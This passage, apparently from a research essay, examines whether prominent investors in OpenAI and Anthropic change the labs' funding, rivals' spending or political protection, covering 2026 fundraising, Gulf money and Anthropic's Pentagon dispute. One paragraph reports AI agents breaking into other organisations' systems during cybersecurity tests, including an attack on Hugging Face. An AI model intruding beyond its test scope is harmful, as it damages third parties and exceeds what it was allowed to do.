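Although its IPO was already oversubscribed, Anthropic planned a live-streamed event for potential investors with Dario Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic probably did not need Dimon's help to sell all the shares, but it evidently thought a famous banker could still be useful.

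### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI's fundraising in the same months is a harder test, because OpenAI had equally famous backers but much less success. It wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* in early October that several funds from the United Arab Emirates might together invest up to $10 billion as anchor investors. One was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that had already backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. BlackRock, the American asset manager, was also in talks.

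OpenAI presented the $1.4 trillion valuation as fixed although it had not settled on a lead investor, so it was asking investors to accept a price that no buyer had yet negotiated.

It did not get that price. On 31 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that OpenAI had secured $11 billion of its $20 billion goal. Investors had wired roughly $11 billion by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A week later, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* relayed a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. But on 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had given investors more time and was still trying to reach $20 billion.

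The investors included Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and the group from the UAE. Few companies could attract more respected backers, but the round still fell short of its target, which shows that famous names are not enough when investors dislike the price.

Falling markets explain part of the difficulty. Investors were selling technology shares because they worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and about new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. But OpenAI lowered its goal before the vote on 3 November, so the election result cannot have caused that cut, although some investors may have anticipated the outcome. Anthropic faced the same markets and still received roughly $500 billion of orders later in November.

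The labs' finances differed much more than their backers. Exame reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, including pay in shares, about 24 times Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI was still asking for nearly as high a valuation as Anthropic, and some investors concluded that the two valuations should not be so similar. OpenAI could point to fast growth of its own, with 1.2 billion weekly users and a forecast that revenue would triple to $105 billion in 2027.

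Coatue, Sequoia, Founders Fund and MGX had backed both labs, so their names can't easily explain why one sale succeeded and the other struggled. The comparison is imperfect because investors can sell listed shares within seconds, while a private stake may take months to sell, and the names might have helped both labs equally. But it suggests that by late 2026, investors were paying more attention to the labs' financial accounts than to their backers.

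#### What the anchor may have done

The UAE group did end up with a large role. On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that the group would probably be the largest investor, committing several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing several hundred million. If others hesitated because they feared the round would fail, a commitment that large could have reassured them. But because MGX had already invested in OpenAI, they could learn little new about the company from its participation.

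It is unclear from these reports whether the anchor investor attracted others or only covered a shortfall they had left. The round was still short of $20 billion nearly a month after the first money arrived, so any reassurance to other investors was limited. But without the UAE funds, OpenAI might have raised much less than $11 billion by early November.

OpenAI also worked with banks to raise money from rich individuals and ordinary savers, as it had in March, when individuals supplied more than $3 billion. OpenAI's famous backers may have mattered more to these investors than to BlackRock.

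#### How much replacement money was there?

Three companies provided most of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Nairametrics (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion, while Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Everyone else put in about $12 billion. In the much smaller autumn round, SoftBank was discussing far less than it committed in March, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia was among the reported participants, so the $15 billion reported in November came mainly from other investors. Their appetite for OpenAI shares had not collapsed. OpenAI lacked another investment of $30 billion or $50 billion, which very few companies can make.

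This matters for the replaceability defence. Suppose a fund had withdrawn $3 billion from OpenAI's round in mid-November, when the company was still about $5 billion short of its goal. No other investors were waiting to buy the shares at that price. If there was a 70% chance that nobody would replace the money, withdrawing would have directly reduced OpenAI's funding by $2.1 billion on average. In the same week, a fund that gave up $3 billion of Anthropic's IPO shares would have had almost no effect on Anthropic's budget.

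OpenAI could probably have found more buyers by accepting a lower valuation. If it sold $20 billion of new shares at a pre-investment valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would own 1.6% of the company. At $1 trillion, they would own 2%. The existing owners would give up only 0.4 percentage points more for the same cash, so a lower price looks like a cheap way to make up for a missing backer.

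But the lower price would also have cut the reported value of every earlier investment and of the shares OpenAI gives its staff, and it would have been an awkward starting point for an IPO planned for 2027. A company may therefore prefer raising less money to accepting a low price that people will remember. A backer willing to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation provided cash and helped OpenAI defend that valuation, while a replacement investing at $1 trillion would have provided only cash.

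### When the investor is also a supplier

Strategic partners provide much of the labs' capital. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March, or about two thirds. The $26 billion private sale to technology companies was almost a quarter of what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November. After the IPO, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet together owned close to 30% of Anthropic.

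Some of this money returns to its investors, as when a lab funded by Nvidia buys Nvidia's chips. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, the two companies also agreed that Amazon would host OpenAI's models and sell them to businesses, and that they would share the revenue. Critics call such arrangements circular financing and worry that they make demand look stronger than it is.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and, because of the deal, the lab buys an extra $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker earns $6 billion on the chips, so it profits overall if the shares are worth more than $4 billion. A pension fund that paid $10 billion for the same shares would profit only if they were worth more than $10 billion. An onlooker should therefore learn much less about the lab's value from the chipmaker's purchase than from the pension fund's.

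The result changes if chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid the same price, the chipmaker earns nothing extra by selling to the lab, so it needs the shares to be worth $10 billion, just as the pension fund does. The strength of a supplier's backing as evidence therefore depends partly on how easily the supplier could have sold its products to someone else.

In either case, the lab has in effect exchanged shares for chips, which it can use to train a model. But outsiders may mistake this one deal for two separate sources of demand, $10 billion for the lab's shares and $10 billion for chips. If they then value both companies more highly, the deal can attract more capital than it justifies.

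A lab's plans can draw in outside money that never appears in its funding rounds. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, raised about $20 billion in November 2026, half by selling stock and half by borrowing. Investors had been asking how Oracle would pay for its expansion and whether it depended too much on OpenAI. According to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, Oracle then said that the financing for its OpenAI contract was in place, including finance from its own vendors. Oracle's shareholders and lenders had thus helped to finance OpenAI's computing capacity.

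This capital came in because OpenAI promised to pay Oracle over many years. A famous investor may make that promise more believable, because its backing suggests that someone will keep funding the lab. But the investor's cash would also make the promise more believable, and we can't separate the effect of the cash from that of the fame using the reports on Oracle.

### Do rivals lose money or spend more?

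Backing one lab might take money away from its competitors, but it might also frighten them into spending more. In the second case, total spending on AI would rise even if other investors could have supplied every dollar in the first lab's round.

Microsoft's internal emails show how fear of a competitor can lead to an investment. In June 2019 chief technology officer Kevin Scott emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email was released in 2024 as part of the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had at first dismissed the work of Google's and OpenAI's researchers, but became "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train language models with Microsoft's. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, even though Google had published the design. Nadella copied the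 finance chief into his reply and said the email explained why he wanted to go ahead.

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the next month. Google's spending had helped bring new money into a competing lab without reducing Google's own AI budget. The emails are unusually good evidence because the executives were explaining the decision to each other privately at the time. But Scott was worried about Google's technology and computing systems, and his argument did not depend on who had invested in any company. Microsoft also invested because it hoped that working with OpenAI would improve its own infrastructure.

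Events in 2026 offer some evidence that labs can also hurt each other's funding. Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026) reports that an investor with stakes in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI had lost the most from Anthropic's stock market debut. Investors could now check the price of Anthropic's shares every day, and OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation looked expensive in comparison. A high valuation for one lab can thus help a rival by suggesting that the whole industry is valuable, or hurt it by making the rival look like a worse investment.

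Anthropic does not seem to have used up the money OpenAI needed. Even if investors in Anthropic's IPO asked for three times what they wanted, about $86 billion of real demand went unmet, many times the $5 billion OpenAI was missing. Some of these investors may not have been allowed to buy private shares. Others evidently preferred cash or other investments to OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors ready to replace a backer of one lab may therefore be unwilling or unable to fund another, even in the same month.

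Many large investors, including Sequoia, Coatue, Founders Fund, MGX, Amazon and Nvidia, own shares in both labs. Google has invested in Anthropic while developing its own competing models. When a fund backs two rivals, outsiders can infer that it expects AI to be profitable, but not which company it thinks is better. Its backing therefore does more to endorse the industry than to move capital from one lab to the other.

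Whether such a fund adds to the total depends on where its money would otherwise have gone. MGX raised close to $50 billion in 2026 to invest in AI, so investing in one lab did not necessarily reduce what it could invest in the other. In the same year, Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek was reported to be close to raising $12 billion. Investors may have backed several competitors at once because enthusiasm for one lab spread to the others, or because they had separately noticed how fast AI products were selling.

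A backer's name probably has little to do with the kind of alarm Scott described. Microsoft's executives would have had just as much reason to worry if an unknown fund had paid for the same computing systems and language model. So the replaceability defence applies fairly well to this effect, because if someone else would have paid for the work that alarmed a rival, refusing to invest would not have prevented the rival's response.

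## Does reputable backing give a lab political cover?

Governments can help a lab with contracts, electricity and export licences, and they can hurt it with investigations and bans. Political cover from a lab's backers is hard to detect because officials rarely explain why they left a company alone. Frontier labs also have their own lobbyists, popular products and military customers, which may also protect them.

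### Four ways a backer might protect a lab

A well-connected backer can introduce a lab's managers to officials who would otherwise ignore them. But labs can also pay lobbyists to arrange meetings, and many officials would want to meet anyone who builds powerful AI. The backer's connections made a difference if officials turned the lab away before the backer got involved, or kept turning away similar labs that had no such backer. Diaries and emails could show whether this happened, but a photograph of the backer and the lab's chief executive with the president would show only that they met.

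Partners can also take a lab's side in a dispute. A company that sells a lab's models to the government may defend the lab simply to protect its own sales, as it would for a supplier in which it owned no shares. Its support is better evidence of political cover if it goes beyond what would protect those sales, or if the partner loses something by giving it. Even then, the support protected the lab only if some official acted differently because of it.

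When a sovereign wealth fund invests in a lab, the government behind the fund has a reason to want the lab to succeed. It might offer land and power for data centres, or complain to US officials about how they treat the lab. The clearest evidence of political cover would be a diplomat raising the lab's case. Friendly treatment alone is weak evidence, because a country that wants American chips may court every American lab, whether or not its fund has invested.

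Officials may also spare a lab because too much depends on it. If hospitals and army units use its models every day, a ban would hurt them too. The lab would have this protection whoever owned its shares. Its backers contribute to it only if they helped create the dependence, for example by building the lab's models into software that the government already used. The protection also requires officials to think the lab is hard to replace. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies and said that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place.

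### OpenAI's launch at the White House

On 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Sam Altman appeared with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison. OpenAI named SoftBank, itself, Oracle and MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, as the first shareholders. Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

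Son and Ellison already had ties to Trump. Son had stood beside him a month before Stargate's launch to promise $100 billion of investment in the United States, and Ellison had supported him for years. But Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was then one of Trump's main advisers. Soon after the launch, Musk wrote online that Stargate's backers did not have the money. Trump kept supporting the project. If its backers' connections ever protected OpenAI, this was probably one of the times they did.

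However, most presidents would welcome a promise of $500 billion and new jobs, and OpenAI was already the best-known AI company in the world. Work on the first site, in Texas, had begun before Trump took office. The public record shows only a correlation between well-connected backers and presidential support. It would help to know who first proposed a White House launch, and whether Altman had tried to arrange one alone. SoftBank may have helped mainly by making the $500 billion believable, as Musk did for the $1 billion that OpenAI announced in 2015.

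### What Gulf investment gives each side

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, but in the message he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

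His main reason was the amount of money. WIRED, which obtained the message, reported that he thought the Middle East had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to it. Other labs were already working with Gulf governments, so he thought Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it alone held back. He still opposed building large data centres in the region because, unlike a purely financial stake, they could give an authoritarian government computing power to use for military dominance or leverage over democracies.

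This reasoning fits badly with the replaceability defence. If Amodei was right that Anthropic would struggle without Gulf capital, a Gulf fund could not claim in 2025 that someone else would have supplied the same money. But he was justifying an unpopular decision, so he had reason to exaggerate the need. By the time of Anthropic's oversubscribed IPO in November 2026, the company could easily have replaced any one fund.

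In WIRED's account, Amodei worried that the hope of further investment would give these governments soft power over Anthropic and make their requests harder to refuse. His answer was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to hold firm if the funds asked for more. Nothing in the account suggests that he wanted political help from these governments.

OpenAI has closer ties to the region. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that it would develop with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others. The Emirati government therefore has much more at stake in OpenAI's success than MGX's shares. But the American and Emirati governments both wanted the UAE to buy American chips, so they might have made this deal even if MGX had never invested in OpenAI.

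#### What the funds gain

A lab can also make its investors look more respectable. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. When OpenAI named MGX alongside SoftBank and Oracle at the White House launch, it presented a firm with close ties to the Emirati state as an ordinary partner in American infrastructure. That may reassure American officials who worry about sending the UAE advanced chips, and companies deciding whether to work there.

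A Gulf fund may benefit more from having its money accepted by Anthropic than by OpenAI, because Amodei had publicly warned about authoritarian governments having AI. Onlookers could reasonably infer that a fund he accepted had met some standard, although he said he took Gulf money reluctantly and because he needed it.

A fund limited to a purely financial stake still gets this benefit, since it can announce that it owns part of a respected lab without having votes or access to technical secrets. The size of the benefit is a guess. A survey experiment could estimate it by describing a sovereign fund to officials or business leaders, mentioning its stake in Anthropic to a random half of them, and comparing the two groups' opinions of the fund. Singapore's GIC would probably gain less than a Gulf fund, because it already has a good reputation in the West.

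### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's backers had a chance to protect it from a hostile government. Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

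On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

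Hegseth's announcement turned some of Anthropic's partners into a weakness. Amazon and Microsoft both sell to the military, so if he had enforced the ban as he announced it, they would have had to give up either those sales or Anthropic. A pension fund has no defence contracts to lose, so even an obscure one might have been a safer shareholder than a famous technology company. But Anthropic would have been vulnerable even if neither company had owned any of its shares, because it relied on them for computing power and customers.

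#### What the backers did

Most of what we know about the backers' private efforts comes from anonymous sources. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the dispute came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth. Two people briefed on the meeting said Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips.

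Other investors kept quiet in public too. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. So their silence doesn't mean they had abandoned the company.

Some investors were also contacting people they knew in the administration, according to two sources in Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026). The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in touch with Anthropic's executives. The investors did not always side with the lab. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Qatar's sovereign fund and MGX had both invested by then, but the article mentions no attempt by a Gulf government to help. Reporters could easily have missed a private call from a diplomat.

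On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, said in a public letter that it was concerned about the use of such a label in a procurement dispute, without naming Anthropic. OpenAI, a rival with no reason to protect Anthropic's share price, also belongs to the council, and one of its policy staff said publicly that OpenAI was working to have the label removed. Technology companies had a common interest in stopping the government from using the label against one of them, whether or not they had invested in Anthropic.

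Microsoft, which has invested in Anthropic, went furthest, but it argued as a supplier protecting its business. In a court brief of 10 March, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to suspend the label for existing contracts while the two sides negotiated. It said it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military, and that removing it at once would be expensive and could hamper American forces. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its suppliers no such period.

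But Microsoft also took a position close to Anthropic's on the original dispute, writing that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or allow machines to start a war on their own. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign that Microsoft was willing to take on the federal government at important moments. Microsoft publicly opposed a major customer, a risk that a purely financial investor would not have faced, so this is the best evidence in the dispute that a partner gave Anthropic more than ordinary commercial support.

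#### Whether it changed anything

The industry council's letter came too late to stop the label. Hegseth's formal notice to Anthropic was dated 3 March, the day before the letter.

The notice was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, but did not forbid military contractors from dealing with it in their other work. Investors had been trying to avoid a ban covering all Pentagon contractors, but there is a simpler explanation for the narrower notice than their influence. Lin found that the law Hegseth cited gave him no power to impose the broader ban, and his own lawyers may have told him so.

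Private talks also continued. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". People involved in the discussions told Semafor that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute. Then a news site published an angry message that Amodei had sent his staff on 27 February, attacking OpenAI and Trump. Wingfield, Woo and colleagues, in *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*, say the message derailed the talks. Amodei apologised for its tone the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

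Hegseth had approved the label before the leak, so the leak cannot explain it. The leak may explain why the talks failed, and it makes the investors' influence even harder to judge. If they had been close to persuading the White House, the failure of the talks would have hidden that. But officials may have wanted a settlement simply because the military was using Claude.

Anthropic then challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She quoted a trade associations' brief, which described terminated contracts and confusion among government suppliers, as evidence that the punishment would discourage others from speaking out. The government had not disputed that point. But she relied on officials' own posts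 and memos to conclude that they wanted to punish Anthropic's speech, so the associations' support probably had little effect on the result.

Anthropic lost in Washington, where it had even more support. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Mission-driven investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Mission Driven Finance, signed another. Only one brief supported the government. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are not listed under their own names, though the industry council joined a brief.

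In April the judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the dangers of interfering in military purchasing during a conflict. In September they upheld the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the president and his secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Judges are supposed to follow the law regardless of how many respected people support one side, so the ruling is weak evidence about what a backer can achieve by talking privately to an official.

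Michael said in early September that the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case in October.

Famous backers did not fully reassure Anthropic's business customers. More than 100 of them contacted the company with worries about the government's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. This fits the German survey experiments in which authorities' criticism of an organisation outweighed strong support from its peers. But Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store a few days after Trump's order, perhaps because consumers admired Anthropic for refusing.

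#### How much Anthropic's own importance helped

Anthropic's technology explains the government's continued interest better than the company's investors do. A lab with the same technology and unknown investors could have expected similar attention. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened the company. In April, after briefing officials from several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials that month, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using the model, according to news reports.

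This importance did not protect Anthropic. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security and taking away its right to refuse. Officials who depend on a lab have a reason to control it as well as to keep it running.

Some of that dependence did come from backers. Anthropic's models first reached classified work through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft could warn about disruption only because it had already put Claude into military products. An ordinary investment fund could not have done either. But Amazon and Microsoft could have distributed Claude without investing in Anthropic, so the benefit came more from their business with the lab than from their investment.

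### When famous partners attract investigators

Prominent backers can also bring a lab regulatory scrutiny it would otherwise have avoided. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff wrote that the investors had obtained shares of the labs' revenue, some influence over the labs, and commitments from the labs to spend much of the invested money on the investors' cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers, reduce competitors' access to computing power and skilled workers, and give the investors sensitive information about the labs.

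The report did not find that anyone had broken the law. But the Commission would have had little reason to study the investment if a pension fund had bought the same shares. In this case, a less famous investor would have caused the lab fewer political problems.

The labs faced more serious questions after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that the Commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part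 in the attack, so the intrusions may not have prompted it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders, some of the best connected in the world, did not prevent either inquiry. They might still have softened the response by persuading officials to drop a penalty or accept voluntary promises. To show this, we would need records of what officials planned before and after they heard from a backer. Comparing labs is unlikely to help, because almost every frontier lab has prominent investors or a very large parent company. An administration that wanted to avoid strict AI regulation might also have been lenient with a lab that had no famous backers.

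The Senate inquiry allows one limited comparison. Amazon, Nvidia and Sequoia had invested in both labs, but Hawley's inquiry was into OpenAI, so these shared investors cannot explain his choice. The scale of the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part, is a more obvious reason.

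## Is prestige itself replaceable?

Someone who relies on the replaceability defence can accept that a respected name helps a lab but reply that another respected investor would have invested instead. The lab would then have had an equally good endorsement, so the first investor's name would have made as little difference as its money.

This reply is strongest when an investor's name serves as evidence that a lab is good. An investor whose judgement is worth following backs a lab because it has seen something good there, and other skilled investors who look will often see it too. In the earlier example, expert investors had private evidence that was right 80% of the time, and the lab was as likely to fail as to succeed. Suppose one of these experts has favourable evidence but refuses to invest on moral grounds. If the lab then approaches three others, each with independent evidence, there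 is about an 89% chance that at least one will invest. If experts' evidence is right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 96%. So the better a group of investors is at recognising good labs, the more easily one of them can replace another.

The calculation assumes that three other investors of equal standing exist, have money available and judge the lab by the same standard. Those assumptions are reasonable for venture capital firms looking at a promising company, but much less so for people whose approval matters because they worry about AI.

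### A formula with two terms

We can extend the basic formula for the direct effect to include the name:

**total effect = (amount invested × probability that nobody replaces it) + (capital the name brings in × probability that no equal name replaces it)**

In an example with invented numbers, an investor puts $20 million into a lab when there is a 90% chance that someone else would have supplied the money. The expected direct effect is $2 million, but the investor's name also adds $30 million to the lab's next round.

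If there is an 80% chance that an investor with an equally good name would have stepped in, the name's effect is $30 million × 0.20 = $6 million, and the total is $8 million. If the chance is only 20%, the effect is $30 million × 0.80 = $24 million, and the total is $26 million. The table shows how the total changes if the name brings in more or less than $30 million.

| Capital the name brings in | Total if an equal name steps in 80% of the time | Total if an equal name steps in 20% of the time |
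|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| $30 million | $8 million | $26 million |
| $100 million | $22 million | $82 million |

Most of the variation comes from the two numbers in the second term. Raising the chance that someone replaces the money from 90% to 95% lowers each total by only $1 million. Nobody has measured how much capital a particular backer's name brought to a frontier lab, or how often an equal name would have replaced it. A critic of an investment could therefore arrive at $82 million and a defender at $3 million, both using plausible numbers.

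As long as an investor has to buy shares to lend its name, the name cannot be easier to replace than the money, because an equally respected replacement would bring money too. In the first version of the example, there is an 80% chance that an equally respected investor steps in, a 10% chance that only an unknown fund does, and a 10% chance that nobody does, so the money has a 90% chance of being replaced and the name an 80% chance. The reply can therefore succeed completely only if respected investors are as plentiful as investors in general.

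However, the formula overstates the loss when a less famous investor replaces the first. If the second investor's name brought in $10 million and the first's would have brought in $30 million, the lab would lose $20 million, not $30 million. The formula also counts only capital. One could measure recruitment by swapping the $30 million for the number of extra researchers who join because of the name, but that number is just as hard to observe.

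### What makes a name scarce

Respected investors are hardest to replace when a lab is new, because few people are ready to back it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of Anthropic's first investors. He told Big Technology in 2025 that with such an investment "you have essentially no data", so he had decided based on the people. He had met Dario Amodei through Amodei's girlfriend at the time, whom Schmidt knew socially, and they had talked about technology while Amodei was at OpenAI. Another famous technologist without that connection might have needed months to become as confident, or might never have considered investing.

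Hsu's survey of startups suggests that even money can be hard to replace in a first professional round. Of the 149 startups that gave details of their offers, 98 had received only one for that round, although most were raising money during the internet boom. Some may have stopped looking once they had an offer they liked, so other investors might have been willing to back them. Tallinn may also be right that well-known AI founders are different.

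Among startups with several offers, those that turned down their highest valuation gave up $173.9 million in valuation between them, an average of about a third of the valuation they accepted. Hsu reasoned that if investors supplied only money, competition should have pushed their offers to the same startup towards the same price. He concluded that what they provide besides money may be more distinctive than the money. The founders presumably would not have accepted so much less if an equally attractive investor had matched the highest valuation, though they may have wanted the investor's advice and contacts more than its name.

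Expertise can also make an investor's name scarce, though its value depends on the audience. *Disentangling the Multiple Effects of Affiliate Reputation on Resource Attraction* followed Belgian firms that had taken money from venture capitalists. Later financiers responded more to a venture capitalist's experience in the firm's industry than to its prominence in the media, while prospective employees responded more to media prominence. A lab that had a celebrity investor instead of a little-known AI specialist might therefore find it easier to hire but harder to raise money. The study also found that venture capitalists' characteristics influenced financiers more than employees, which seems to conflict with the AngelList experiments. However, it observed real firms, whose investors were not assigned at random, so part of the financiers' response may reflect the help that experienced investors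 gave.

A reputation for caution about AI is probably scarcer than a reputation for making money. Hundreds of funds have backed a successful technology company, but in 2021 few people were both rich enough to lead Anthropic's first round and well known for fearing the technology. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were two of them, and both invested in that round. If Tallinn had declined and nobody had replaced him, a recruit worried about AI could still have seen Moskovitz among the investors, so Anthropic would have kept some of the endorsement.

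Such people are hard to replace because there are few of them and because they may all refuse for the same reason. Suppose that five others have the same standing and that each has a 50% chance of accepting. If they decide independently, the chance that all five decline is about 3%. But these people often know each other and read the same arguments. If there is a 30% chance that they share a doubt serious enough to make them all refuse, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance that all five decline rises to about 32%. When the first investor refuses because of a doubt about the lab's safety, the others are also more likely to have that doubt. Five safety-minded investors may therefore be a much less reliable source of replacements than five venture firms.

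Whether a sovereign fund's name is replaceable depends on whether the lab needs any government or one particular government. A lab that wants a patient state investor can choose among funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Singapore and elsewhere. It has fewer options if it wants help from Singapore's government in particular, though even then it could turn to Temasek, an investment company Singapore also owns, instead of GIC.

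Finally, the first investor of its kind may reassure similar investors more than later ones can. The trustees of a cautious pension fund may be reluctant to buy shares that no similar fund owns. Once one respected pension fund has bought them, a second purchase reassures the trustees less. The first fund has this influence even if it knows nothing special about the lab. But if several pension funds were about to invest anyway, the first may have led the others to invest only a few months sooner.

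### Why the tenth famous backer adds less

When investors' names work as evidence, each new name adds less because less doubt remains. With the expert investors from the example, the first investment raises the lab's chance of success from 50% to 80%. A second expert with independent evidence raises it to 94%, and a third to about 98%. By the tenth, an onlooker would already be almost certain, so the extra name would make no noticeable difference.

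A later investor's endorsement adds even less if it relies on the same information as earlier ones. Colombo, Meoli and Vismara make this point about companies with several prestigious partners in *Signalling in science-based IPOs*. If two venture firms read the same accounts and interview the same customers, the second firm's approval largely repeats the first's. A partner who can judge a different aspect of the company should still add a good deal.

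They tested this on 254 biotechnology companies that went public in Europe between 1990 and 2009, whose investors had to judge both the science and the business. Companies linked to prestigious universities had higher valuations, and the benefit did not shrink when they also had prestigious venture capitalists or banks. University links mattered more when the company's own leading scientists were less distinguished, which is consistent with the links reassuring people about the science. After regulators tightened the rules for financial markets, prestigious banks and venture capitalists became less valuable to companies, but prestigious universities did not. Perhaps the rules gave investors some of the assurance they had previously taken from the banks and venture capitalists. If so, regulation can also replace prestige.

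*How much prestige is enough?* (Pollock, Chen and colleagues, 2010) found a similar pattern in 257 software companies that went public. Each additional prestigious venture capitalist or bank raised a company's valuation by less than the one before, but the benefits of prestigious executives and directors kept accumulating steadily. The researchers had predicted this difference because investors and banks mainly certify a company, while executives and directors also work for it. So a famous backer who joins a lab's board and is useful there may remain valuable even when another famous shareholder would add little. Neither study assigned partners at random, so better companies may have attracted better partners, but that alone would not easily explain why the benefits tapered off only for investors and banks.

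By March 2026 Anthropic had so many shareholders that one more name could hardly have mattered to most onlookers. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, puts the number at roughly 270 besides the largest. A late investor's name can therefore be unimportant even if no other investor would have replaced it. In the formula, the capital that the name brings in is close to zero, so the second probability hardly matters.

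The biotechnology results suggest an exception for a backer who can vouch for something other investors cannot. If a lab has a hundred investors who believe in its revenue but none with a reputation for judging safety, the first backer with that reputation would still tell people something new, even in a late round.

### Where a displaced investor takes its name

The calculation so far covers only one lab. But when a prestigious investor takes a place that an equally prestigious one would have filled, the displaced investor is free to go elsewhere. Tallinn wanted to displace money from investors who don't care about safety. If the displaced investor is famous, it can take both its money and its endorsement to a rival lab that cares less about safety.

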